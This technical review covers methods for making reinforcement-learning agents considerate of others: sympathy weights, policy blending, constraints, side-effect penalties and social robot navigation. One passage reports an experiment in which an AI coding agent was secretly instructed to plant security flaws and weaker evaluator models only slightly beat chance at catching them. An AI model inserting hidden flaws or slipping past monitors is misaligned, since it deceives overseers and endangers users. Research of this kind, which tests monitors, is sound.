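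Tests of a fixed weight show why a variable one is attractive. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) tested an agent that placed a fixed weight of 0.6 on its partner's welfare in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Over 100 rounds, the agent cooperated 97–100% of the time, whatever its partner did, so a selfish partner could exploit it. Senadeera and colleagues' rule reduces the weight on a partner's welfare when that partner gets ahead, but it would still increase the weight for an agent that only appeared to be badly off.

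**Pac-Man.** The learning agent plays Pac-Man, who eats pellets in a maze while a ghost chases him. He earns 10 points per pellet and 100 for winning, and loses 500 if the ghost catches him. After eating a power pellet, he can briefly harm the ghost for 50 points. With $c = 1$, the sympathetic agent harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more often. Senadeera and colleagues suspect this is because always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn. Some fixed weights also gave a high win rate and little harm, but others didn't, and a designer may not know beforehand which to choose.

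Two agents collect pellets of different colours, and only the learning agent can open a door that the other needs. It loses 1 point for opening the door, so a selfish agent has no reason to do so. The sympathetic agent opened the door and finished its own task, although it did so a little less often when only one of the other agent's pellets was behind the door. Raising $c$ made it open the door more often but win less.

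### A weight that is too high

If $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1, as Senadeera and colleagues intend, each value of $c$ limits the weights to a certain range. The table compares this range with the average weights they report for the smallest Pac-Man maze.

| $c$ | Range the formula allows | Weight when harming the ghost | Weight when being killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
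| 1 | 0.27–0.73 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.05–0.95 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.01–0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The weights move in the right direction, towards the ghost's rewards when Pac-Man is about to harm it and towards his own when he is about to die. But a weight of 0.86 should be impossible at $c = 1$, because sigmoid(1) is 0.73. Averaging can't explain the difference, since an average can't exceed the largest value averaged.

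A weight of 0.86 requires $\rho = \ln(0.86/0.14) \approx 1.8$, so the gap in the state Pac-Man actually reached was about 1.8 times the largest gap in any state the model predicted. If the model had predicted the actual state correctly, the denominator would have included that state and $\rho$ could not have exceeded 1. The same calculation gives about 1.9 at $c = 0.5$, so this is unlikely to be a fluke. Unless the code differs from the published formula, the model was failing to predict what the state looks like when Pac-Man is killed. According to the paper, $\rho$ stays within its limits only if the model is well trained, but the method tolerates some model error.

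In this case, the error made Pac-Man protect himself more strongly, which was probably harmless. The same error with the opposite sign would make an agent neglect its own interests. Errors may also be most likely in disasters, which matter most, because a trained agent rarely experiences them.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

For the same maze, the inferred reward for the ghost was −290 for being harmed and 28 for killing Pac-Man. Both values seem plausible. But the inferred reward for a step in which nothing else happened was −257, nearly as bad as being harmed. In the next larger maze, an uneventful step was worse than being harmed, at −224 compared with −150.

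With these numbers and equal weights in the blend, Pac-Man loses 0.5 × (1 + 257) = 129 points for an uneventful step and 0.5 × (500 − 28) = 236 for being killed, so two uneventful steps are penalised more than being killed. This may be why changing $c$ made little difference in Pac-Man except at $c = 0$, where the weights are always equal. A considerate agent with badly inferred rewards could harm itself without helping anyone.

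Protecting the ghost itself depends less on the variable weight. When Pac-Man harms the ghost, he gains 50 points and the ghost loses 290, so on immediate rewards alone, the blended reward for harming it is negative at any $\beta$ below 0.85. The weight matters here only if the inferred reward is badly wrong.

In the second door world, the method inferred that the other agent received a reward of −3.3 each time the learning agent ate one of its own pellets. The two agents were not competing for pellets, but the game ended when the learning agent had eaten all of its pellets, so the inference may be partly right, or it may reflect a coincidence. Senadeera and colleagues think this negative reward helps explain why the learning agent won less often as $c$ rose.

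Another problem is that an agent's choices show which actions it prefers in a given state, but not how well off it is there. Adding 100 to the value of every action available to the ghost in one state would predict the same behaviour. But $\rho$ compares the ghost's overall value with Pac-Man's, so it depends on a quantity that the ghost's choices don't determine.

Projection needs no observations of the other agent's choices, but it fails when that agent's needs differ from the projecting agent's own. Inference can handle such differences if there is plenty of relevant behaviour to learn from. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that an agent use projection as a first guess when it meets someone new, then correct the guess as evidence comes in. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly wrong for it, which would do more for a cat that is present than for a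 person who is absent.

### Policies: choosing one at each step

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) keeps the two kinds of behaviour separate for longer. Its agent first learns two complete policies for Pac-Man. One maximises the game score, which includes 200 points for each ghost eaten. For the other, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from 100 demonstrations by a player who avoids eating ghosts, and the agent learns to maximise that reward.

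Over 100 games, the score-maximising policy averaged 1,676 points. The policy learned from demonstrations averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370, so this policy was considerate and played well.

A third component, the *orchestrator*, chooses which policy controls each step. It is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns which of several options pays best in which circumstances. It observes only how far Pac-Man is from the nearest ghost he could eat. After each choice, it receives

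$$\lambda\big(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\big)$$

where $C$ marks the rewards and values learned from demonstrations, $R$ marks those of the game, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly with $\lambda$. At 0.215 or below it ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A rough calculation explains most of this change. Eating a ghost is worth 200 in the game and about −930 under the rescaled rewards from the demonstrations, so counting only immediate reward, it is a net loss when $930\lambda > 200(1-\lambda)$, or $\lambda > 0.18$. At values around the middle of the range, the orchestrator sensibly used the score-maximising policy when there were no ghosts to eat and the other policy when there were.

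The main claimed advantage of this design is that an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. Noothigattu and colleagues tested it on demonstrations from an artificial agent rather than from people. They trained the agent with a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a rule that was already written down, but leaves open whether it could learn an unwritten rule from people's demonstrations.

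*Artificial Empathy* (2026) has an agent infer another agent's policy by watching the environment. The longer-term aim is to merge the two agents' policies into a joint policy. Knowing what someone would do helps an agent stay out of their way, but copying their actions doesn't necessarily help them.

### Adjusting a trained agent's choices

If an agent has already been trained to pursue its task, retraining it to be considerate may be slow and expensive. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, instead change the agent's action probabilities while it runs. They tested this on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures labelled for ethical violations.

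They first trained an agent for each game to earn as many points as possible. Separately, they trained classifiers, on other games, to read a scene and a possible action and predict whether the action involved killing, deception or another violation. The classifiers were right 89% of the time on average. At each choice, the final probability of an action $a$ is

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{RL}(a) + \alpha\,P_{attribute}(a)$$

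where $P_{RL}$ comes from the trained agent's Q-values and $P_{attribute}$ is higher for actions that the classifier considers innocent.

The table gives points as a percentage of those available. Violations and harm to other characters are measured relative to an agent that chooses at random. Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent away from one kind of violation at a time and averaged the violation totals.

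| Agent | Points | Violations | Harm to other characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 177 |
| Same agent, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 102 |
| Same agent, $\alpha = 1$ (classifier only) | 11.9 | 95 | 96 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Choices based on the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 66 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their run-time method outperforms training-time approaches in ethical behaviour. Its violation totals are lower, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent loses almost half its points and commits about as many violations as one that chooses at random. The artificial conscience, which during training lowers the Q-values of actions that a classifier flags as harmful, removes most of the violations above that random level, and the agent loses only 2 points. A designer who is able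 to retrain the agent should probably do so. The run-time method does better on particular violations. The agent killed half as often as a random one when the classifier alone steered it, whereas the agent with the artificial conscience killed slightly more often than random.

Reducing one kind of violation can also increase another. Less killing and physical harm tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Most people would rather be lied to than killed, but a single figure for "violations" wouldn't distinguish between the two.

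As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, blending makes a harmful action less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the trained agent gives killing a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the blended probability is 0.475, so an agent that samples its action from the blend still kills almost half the time.

Whoever runs the agent can also reverse the adjustment. Mujtaba and colleagues applied their method to the agents with an artificial conscience and made them commit more violations. For killing and deception, the number of violations came close to that of agents trained only for points. They consider this flexibility useful because the original training may have instilled the wrong values. But bystanders don't control $\alpha$, and the operator may gain from lowering it.

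### Two safe policies can be unsafe together

Suppose a robot meets a person in a narrow corridor and will collide with them unless it takes two steps to the same side. A policy that always steps left is safe, and so is one that always steps right. If the robot picks between the two policies at random on each step, half the time it steps once each way and ends up back in the person's path. Averaging the policies' action probabilities has the same result.

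A careful orchestrator wouldn't choose at random, but it can wrongly assume that the policy it chooses will stay in control. In Noothigattu and colleagues' formula, $V^R$ is the value of letting the score-maximising policy continue, and $V^C$ is the value of letting the other policy continue, but the orchestrator may switch between them. For example, the score-maximising policy may eat a power pellet so that it can eat ghosts afterwards, and the orchestrator may then hand control to the policy that leaves ghosts alone. In Pac-Man, this only wastes a pellet.

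It could matter more in the workshop with one shared key, where a self-interested policy takes the key. A considerate policy learned from people who never took the key may have no examples of how to return it, so switching to that policy may not help the next person. To test a blend properly, researchers need to put each policy in the situations that the other creates. The Pac-Man test partly does this, because the policies take turns within a game, but it has few situations where a half-finished plan could hurt anyone.

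Blending the rewards before learning avoids this problem, because the agent learns a single policy for the combined objective. But it is then harder to tell whether an action served the task or the other person. Noothigattu and colleagues considered this option and chose orchestration because they wanted to see which policy produced each action.

### Does considerate reward make an agent moral?

Philosophers distinguish what is good for an agent from what is morally right. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that reinforcement learning methods often blur this distinction. They hold that an agent's behaviour can be called moral only if a separate reward function represents the moral standard, so that people can judge the agent's actions and policies against it.

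Orchestration fails this test. The rewards learned from demonstrations penalise eating ghosts, but they also include small rewards for eating dots and winning, because the demonstrators were playing the game as well as behaving considerately. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling any of the resulting behaviour moral.

What the policy is called doesn't affect the ghosts' safety, but the distinction matters in practice because both policies reward winning. This means $\lambda$ doesn't purely measure concern for ghosts, and a designer can't easily tell how much of the game score the agent is giving up for their sake. The orchestrator also shows which policy acted, but not the reason that made the action right or wrong.

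Their other objection applies to every method that reduces consideration to one number. Moral reasons come in different kinds, and a reason can still matter after it has been outweighed. Someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child has done the right thing, but still has a reason to apologise. If an agent combines the child's life and the broken promise into a single reward, it can't tell from the total that it owes the friend anything.

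Knoks and Slavkovik prefer an approach by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and satisfies them in order of importance. But they object to the fixed order, because the relative importance of moral considerations can depend on the situation. They also object that the approach counts the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and sometimes ranks achievement above other values.

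Sympathy-based learning answers part of this criticism by keeping the agent's rewards separate from the other agent's and varying how much each counts. But it also infers the ghost's goal, which is to kill Pac-Man, so the blended reward partly rewards Pac-Man for dying. The situation-dependent weight keeps that part small, but the method doesn't distinguish goals that deserve consideration from goals that don't.

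## When should side effects be forbidden rather than penalised?

Under a penalty, a caring coefficient or a blend, a large enough gain can still outweigh harm to someone else. A *constraint* is a limit that the agent must keep to, however much reward it forgoes. In a *constrained decision problem*, each step brings a harm $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

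$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit on total harm.

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry supplies through a ward at night. It can go fast and wake many patients, go slowly and wake fewer, or wait until morning. The last three columns show the reward minus the penalty weight times the harm.

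| Option | Reward | Harm | Weight 0.7 | Weight 1 | Weight 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 10 | 10 | **3** | **0** | −3 |
| Go slowly | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

No penalty weight makes the robot go slowly, because going slowly beats going fast only if the weight is above 1.2 and beats waiting only if it is below 0.8. A limit of 5 on harm does make the robot go slowly, because it rules out going fast, and going slowly earns more than waiting. If going slowly earned 6 instead of 4, any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would also work. A penalty can therefore make the robot choose a compromise that does half the harm of going fast only if that compromise keeps more than half the reward.

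However, the formula limits only the average harm. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each night, goes fast on heads and waits on tails. Its average reward is 5 and its average harm is 5, so it meets the limit and earns more than it would by going slowly. But on half the nights it does harm of 10, twice the limit. A designer who wants to protect the patients every night has to apply the limit to each delivery. If the limit is zero, limiting the average is enough, because harm is never negative and can average zero only if it is always zero.

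A constraint also stays the same however much the task matters. If a fast delivery becomes worth 100, a robot with a weight of 1.3 goes fast, while a robot with a limit of 5 still goes slowly. Going slowly is sensible if the robot is carrying towels, but not if it is carrying blood for an emergency operation. Bans suit harms that no benefit from the task could justify, such as injuring a passer-by. For milder harms, the agent needs a way to give up only part of its task.

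### Limiting what the task may lose

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, put the task first and side effects second, but let the agent sacrifice some of its task reward. The amount it may sacrifice is the *slack*, $\delta$. If $V_1^*$ is the most task reward the agent could expect, it considers only policies with

$$V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \ge V_1^*(s_0) - \delta$$

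and chooses the one with the lowest penalty for side effects. In the ward, if the robot has to pick one option outright, it goes fast with a slack of 5, goes slowly with a slack of 6 and waits with a slack of 10.

This method doesn't require converting one objective into the other's units, which helps when one is measured in minutes and the other in cleaning bills. But the slack limits only how much worse the agent does at the task, not how much harm it causes. With a slack of 5, the patients suffer harm of 10 even though a less harmful option exists. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit safety-critical side effects, because it puts the task first.

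The user normally sets the slack, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) also gives an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The algorithm plans the task once as usual and once with every harmful action removed, then takes the difference in value between the two plans. If a robot can push a box over a rug in 20 steps or around it in 26, the slack is 6, ignoring discounting. If no harmless route exists, the algorithm returns infinity.

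The published formula allows the agent to take an action only if the action's Q-value for the task is within $(1-\gamma)\delta$ of the best one. Losing that much at every step forever adds up to the slack $\delta$, so the agent can't exceed it in total. But the experiments use $\gamma = 0.95$, which limits a single decision to a twentieth of the slack. Taken literally, the rule would forbid many detours that the slack was meant to allow, because a detour often loses most of its time in a single decision.

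### Rules that filter actions

Some limits come from laws or codes of conduct, which have definitions and exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a rule against proceeding at a red light, with an exception for turning right when it is safe. To apply this rule, a car also needs definitions under which turning right counts as proceeding and, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

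Neufeld writes such rules in a logic that allows exceptions. At each step, a program called a *normative supervisor* turns the current state into a list of facts, and a theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid. The supervisor can then remove those actions from the agent's choices, or leave them available during training and penalise the agent for breaking a rule.

She compared these approaches in a small Pac-Man game with one ghost. The rules required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and counted eating a ghost as eating a person, which is not benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

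| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Filter during the test only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalty during training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone protected the ghost but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that depended on forbidden moves. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects that a road is private only when it reaches the gate and has to turn back, when it could have chosen another route at the start. Training with the penalty taught the agent to plan around the rule, and the filter caught nearly all the remaining violations. Only one violation got through in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man accidentally ran into the ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

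Neufeld also relays a proof that if a policy that breaks the rules as little as possible exists, some penalty weight will produce one. This is consistent with the ward example, where any weight above 1 makes the robot wait. A penalty can replace a total ban, but perhaps not a limit that allows some harm. The proof also concerns the best policy, which training may not find. The agents trained with the penalty still ate a ghost in roughly one game out of seven.

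An advantage of written rules is that people can change them. When Neufeld added explicit permission to eat the ghost and retrained the agents, they ate as many ghosts as the agent with no rules. The penalty method works less well for duties that arise after a violation. Suppose a robot must keep a ramp clear and, if it can't, must warn people who need the ramp. Once it has blocked the ramp, it may receive the same penalty whether or not it warns anyone.

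### Asking what the agent may change

Forbidding side effects helps only if somebody knows which ones to forbid. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into three groups. The agent may change *free* features and must not change *locked* ones. It doesn't know whether it may change *unknown* features, and treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

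They plan with a linear program. The planner chooses numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, to maximise

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

These numbers must be consistent with the environment's transition probabilities, and $x(s,a)$ must be 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The agent therefore never enters such a state, however much reward it would earn there.

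This ban uses the starting state as its baseline, so it can cause interference. If "dish on the belt" is locked in the sushi world, every state in which the person has eaten the dish is forbidden, and the agent can obey only by stopping the person from eating it. The problem doesn't arise in Zhang and colleagues' tests because the robot is alone.

To avoid tiring the user, the agent asks only about features that could affect its plan. In the main example, a robot has to reach a switch. It could cross a carpet, move one of two boxes or open a door, but it doesn't know which of these the user would mind. A third box and another door are never on a route it would take, so it doesn't ask about them.

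If the agent can ask only one question, it picks the one with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose compared with having asked a better question. Suppose the robot's safe route takes 10 minutes, crossing the carpet takes 4 and going through the door takes 8. If it asks about the door, it could lose 6 minutes, because crossing the carpet might have been fine. If it asks about the carpet, it could lose only 2, because going through the door might have been fine, so it asks about the carpet.

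Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 random layouts of a 6×6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and it took less time. Its advantage over a greedy method was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The experiment measured the quality of the questions but did not put them to real users. It also assumed that the user knows which changes are acceptable, which is less likely if the carpet belongs to somebody else.

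They suggest another category for things the agent may change if it restores them by the end, such as a door it opens and then closes. This would be convenient, but it would let an agent keep a shared tool all day and return it in the evening.

### Learning from feedback and from the room itself

People can also give feedback on an agent's actions instead of answering questions in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in simulations of a robot pushing a box and a car driving through puddles. In the driving simulation, splashing carried a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. The agent used the feedback to train a model to predict penalties in new situations, then planned again with slack.

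| Feedback | What the agent assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | a disapproved action is harmful | can't tell mild harm from severe |
| Lenient approval | only severely harmful actions are bad | never learns about mild harm |
| Correction | every action except the suggested one is bad in that state | somebody has to watch constantly |
| Demonstration | any difference from the person's route is harmful | teaches nothing about places the person didn't go |

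When the side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the least feedback. Strict approval of randomly chosen actions also reduced side effects substantially with 500 queries. Demonstrations did not always help, even when there were more of them, partly because they contain few examples of what not to do. These results come from simulated feedback that was always correct about the side effects, whereas a real passenger may not notice that the car has splashed someone.

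An agent may be able to learn some of people's preferences before anyone gives feedback. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged a place to suit themselves. If a vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. The method simulates the ways people could have produced the present state and looks for the reward function that best explains it.

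For example, suppose people have crossed the room 20 times, and that somebody who didn't care about the vase would break it on 10% of crossings. If nobody cared, the chance of the vase surviving would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If everybody cared and always avoided it, it would be certain to survive, so an intact vase is about eight times as likely if people care about it. The agent learns much less from a clean carpet if walking on it leaves no mark, because the carpet would look the same whether or not people avoided it.

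The method can infer jobs that people want done as well as things to leave alone. It has to know how the world works, and the original version simulates every possible past, which is feasible only in gridworlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exhaustive simulation with learned models that work backwards from the present. The resulting agent could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of an expert performing it. This extends the method to more complex worlds, but recovering a movement skill is quite different from working out what the people in a building would object to.

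The way a room is arranged also mainly reflects the preferences of whoever arranged it. If the staff always leave boxes on a wheelchair ramp, an agent might conclude that the boxes belong there.

### Changing the place instead of the agent

Sometimes it is easier to cover the rug than to teach a robot about rugs. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, the agent plans its task with no knowledge of side effects and shows a person some sample routes. The person then picks the change to the environment with the highest value of

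$$\text{reduction in side-effect penalty} - \text{cost of the change}$$

and the agent plans again. If covering a rug costs 2 and prevents a penalty of 5, the net benefit is 3. The process rejects any change that makes the agent lose more task reward than its slack allows.

In a simulated box-pushing task with 24 possible changes to the room, five sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented the side effects. This worked even when the robot had no harmless route in the original room, where a ban on side effects would have stopped it. Disapproving of individual actions did little good unless the agent generalised from the feedback, because it often switched to another action that was just as bad. In a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, changes to the environment such as filling potholes substantially reduced side effects without requiring feedback to each car.

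Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about a household robot and a self-driving car, with 180 valid responses for each. For the robot, 74% were willing to put up a protective sheet, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. For the car, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes, and 62% would pay $50. But the side effects were splashes on the owner's wall and uncomfortable rides for the car's own passengers, so the results are weak evidence that people would pay to protect strangers. Some changes could also create new bystanders, since a barrier that keeps a robot away from a vase may get in the way of everyone else who uses the room.

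### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The evaluator-based version of attainable utility preservation that Overman and Bayati published in May 2026 sits between a penalty and a constraint. It changes the penalty weight after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss the agent has just caused (from 0 to 1), $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel out one such violation. After a long safe period, the weight may fall far enough for the agent to cause harm again, so the method isn't designed to push violations towards zero.

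Overman and Bayati prove that after step $t$, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar{\lambda}$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose a cautious baseline action. If $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\bar{\lambda} = 1$, the guarantee for a 5% target is only 16% after 100 steps, but 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses. The proof relies on several assumptions:

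- there are finitely many states and actions
- every state has a baseline action that causes no loss
- at least one evaluator gives every other action a different score from the baseline
- the agent finds out the exact loss after each step

If the evaluators give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero, so no penalty weight will prevent it. The last assumption is easier to relax, because a fixed maximum delay in reporting losses, or random errors that average to zero, weakens the guarantee only temporarily.

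Overman and Bayati's method keeps violations within its limit only on average, so a 5% rate could mean that the same person suffers every violation. They acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, where even one violation is too many.

They tested it on 300 real software problems. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough solution. Half the time, on average, the agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution, and the minimal solution was the baseline. The last column, calculated from the first and last rows, gives the share of problems that would be solved by choosing at random between the minimal and thorough solutions, with the odds set to give the same rate of flaws.

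| Target rate of flaws | Actual rate | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, as the theory predicts. But the method solved at most about one percentage point more problems than random choice, or three or four out of 300, so the evaluators seem to have been only slightly better than chance at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. The method also received feedback after each problem on whether the chosen solution contained a flaw. In real use, people may not find that out for months.

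The results from the text adventure game were better. With a 15% target, the agent earned a reward of 55.5, while randomly mixing the cautious and unrestrained agents to get the same violation rate earned about 46. The evaluators may have found ethical violations in a story easier to recognise than security flaws in code.

### When no permitted action completes the task

A ban can leave an agent with no way to do its job, and treating everything unknown as forbidden makes this more likely. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) describe a robot that asks questions until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average. If there is no safe policy, the robot stops. Stopping is a good response when the harm would be serious, but as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, it doesn't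 suit a job that has to go ahead with as little damage as possible.

Other methods let the agent continue. When the slack algorithm returns infinity, the user can choose a finite slack, and the agent does the task with as little harm as it can. When every action breaks some rule, the "lesser evil" mode of Neufeld's supervisor picks the actions that break the fewest. In the text adventure game, Overman and Bayati counted only violations above the minimum possible at each step, so the agent received no penalty for harm it could not avoid.

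The right fallback depends partly on whether the robot can safely stop. A robot that hasn't left its dock can usually wait for an answer. But suppose the robot is halfway through a ward when a nurse parks a bed across the only permitted route. Taking another route would wake the patients, and standing still would block the nurse. If both are banned, the robot has no reason to prefer either, so its designer also has to specify which violation is worse. Counting the broken rules won't settle this, because breaking one may do far more harm than breaking another. The designer therefore still needs penalties, but only for cases where the robot can't obey the ban.

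## How can a robot move and work among people without disturbing them?

A robot moving through a building can affect people without touching anything. They may slow down for it, step out of its path, or wait at a door while it turns round. *Social navigation* is robot movement that respects the safety, comfort and plans of the people nearby.

Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, describe the problem as a search for the path $\tau$ with the lowest

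$$c(\tau) + \lambda\, c_s(\tau, \tilde{\tau})$$

Here $c$ is the robot's own cost, such as travel time, and $\tilde{\tau}$ stands for the paths the robot expects other people to take. The search excludes any path on which the robot would hit someone. The social cost $c_s$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises milder disturbances, such as the discomfort of having a robot close by.

### Costs for entering personal space

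The oldest measure of how much a robot disturbs people is based on distance. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into rings, one for each degree of closeness between people. Later models make this space egg-shaped, because people mind an intrusion from the front more than one from the side or behind. A designer can forbid the robot to cross these boundaries or penalise it for crossing them.

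Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, use a radius of 0.45 m for the person's space and 0.25 m for the robot. The robot therefore intrudes when its centre is less than 0.70 m from the person's. One version of their cost averages the intrusion over the next $N$ steps, where $d_i$ is the distance at step $i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\; 0.70 - d_i)$$

Suppose a robot passes someone who is standing still. It can pass 0.5 m or 0.6 m to one side of them, and it takes a step every 0.375 m. The table gives the intrusion, in metres, at each step.

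| Path | 0.75 m before | 0.375 m before | Level | 0.375 m after | 0.75 m after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m to the side | 0 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 m to the side | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

If the wider path is 0.1 m longer and the robot's own cost is its path length in metres, it takes the wider path when $0.05\lambda > 0.1$, or $\lambda > 2$.

Hirose and colleagues found that taking the minimum over the steps worked better than taking the average. As printed, the minimum formula would give 0 for both paths, because each has a step with no intrusion. They presumably mean the intrusion at the closest approach, which is 0.20 for the first path and 0.10 for the second.

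A penalty based on distance misses much of the disturbance a robot can cause. A robot that stops in a doorway while someone waits a metre away incurs no penalty, even though it is making them wait.

### Avoidance that expects both sides to give way

When two people meet in a corridor, each usually moves over a little. *Reciprocal avoidance* makes a robot do the same. In the best-known method, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), the robot works out which velocities would lead to a collision with each nearby person within a few seconds. It then finds the smallest change in velocity that would prevent the collision, makes half of that change and leaves the other half to the person. If the two need 0.6 m more clearance, the robot moves 0.3 m.

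ORCA guarantees that nobody collides if everyone follows the same rule. A pedestrian looking at a phone doesn't follow it, so the robot ends up 0.3 m short of the clearance it needs and has to correct late. Making no prediction is no better. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot's move surprises a person, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two sidestep back and forth.

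The 1995 *social forces* model gets a similar result more simply. The goal attracts the robot, and people and obstacles repel it, more strongly the closer they are.

### Policies learned from people or from rewards

Instead of relying on hand-written personal-space models and avoidance rules, a robot can learn from recordings of people walking. It can use inverse reinforcement learning to learn preferences, such as which side to pass on and how readily to change speed, and then plan with them. One difficulty is that a two-wheeled robot can't move like a person. Moder, Adhisaputra and Pauli (2024), in *Navigating the Human Maze*, add that recordings of crowds rarely include a map of walls and furniture that a robot could use.

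Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The designer rewards the robot for reaching its destination and penalises it for collisions and for causing discomfort, for example by coming too close or passing on the wrong side. Practising on real crowds would be expensive and dangerous, so the robot usually trains in simulation. Moder and colleagues point out that the simulated people often follow ORCA or the social forces model. A robot trained only among simulated people who always give way may learn to rely on people giving way.

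In *SocNavBench*, Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared one method of each kind with a planner that ignores pedestrians. They chose 33 episodes from recordings of real crowds, with an average of 44 pedestrians per episode, and put a simulated robot among them. The learned method, SA-CADRL, combines deep reinforcement learning with social rules.

| Method | Episodes completed without a collision | Collisions with pedestrians | Average time to goal (s) |
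|---|---|---|---|
| Social forces | 32 of 33 | 1 | 15.9 |
| ORCA | 24 of 33 | 15 | 22.1 |
| SA-CADRL | 18 of 33 | 40 | 15.1 |
| Ignores pedestrians | 9 of 33 | 64 | 16.1 |

The oldest method did best by a wide margin. It took large detours but kept moving at almost full speed. SA-CADRL headed straight for the goal and dodged at the last moment.

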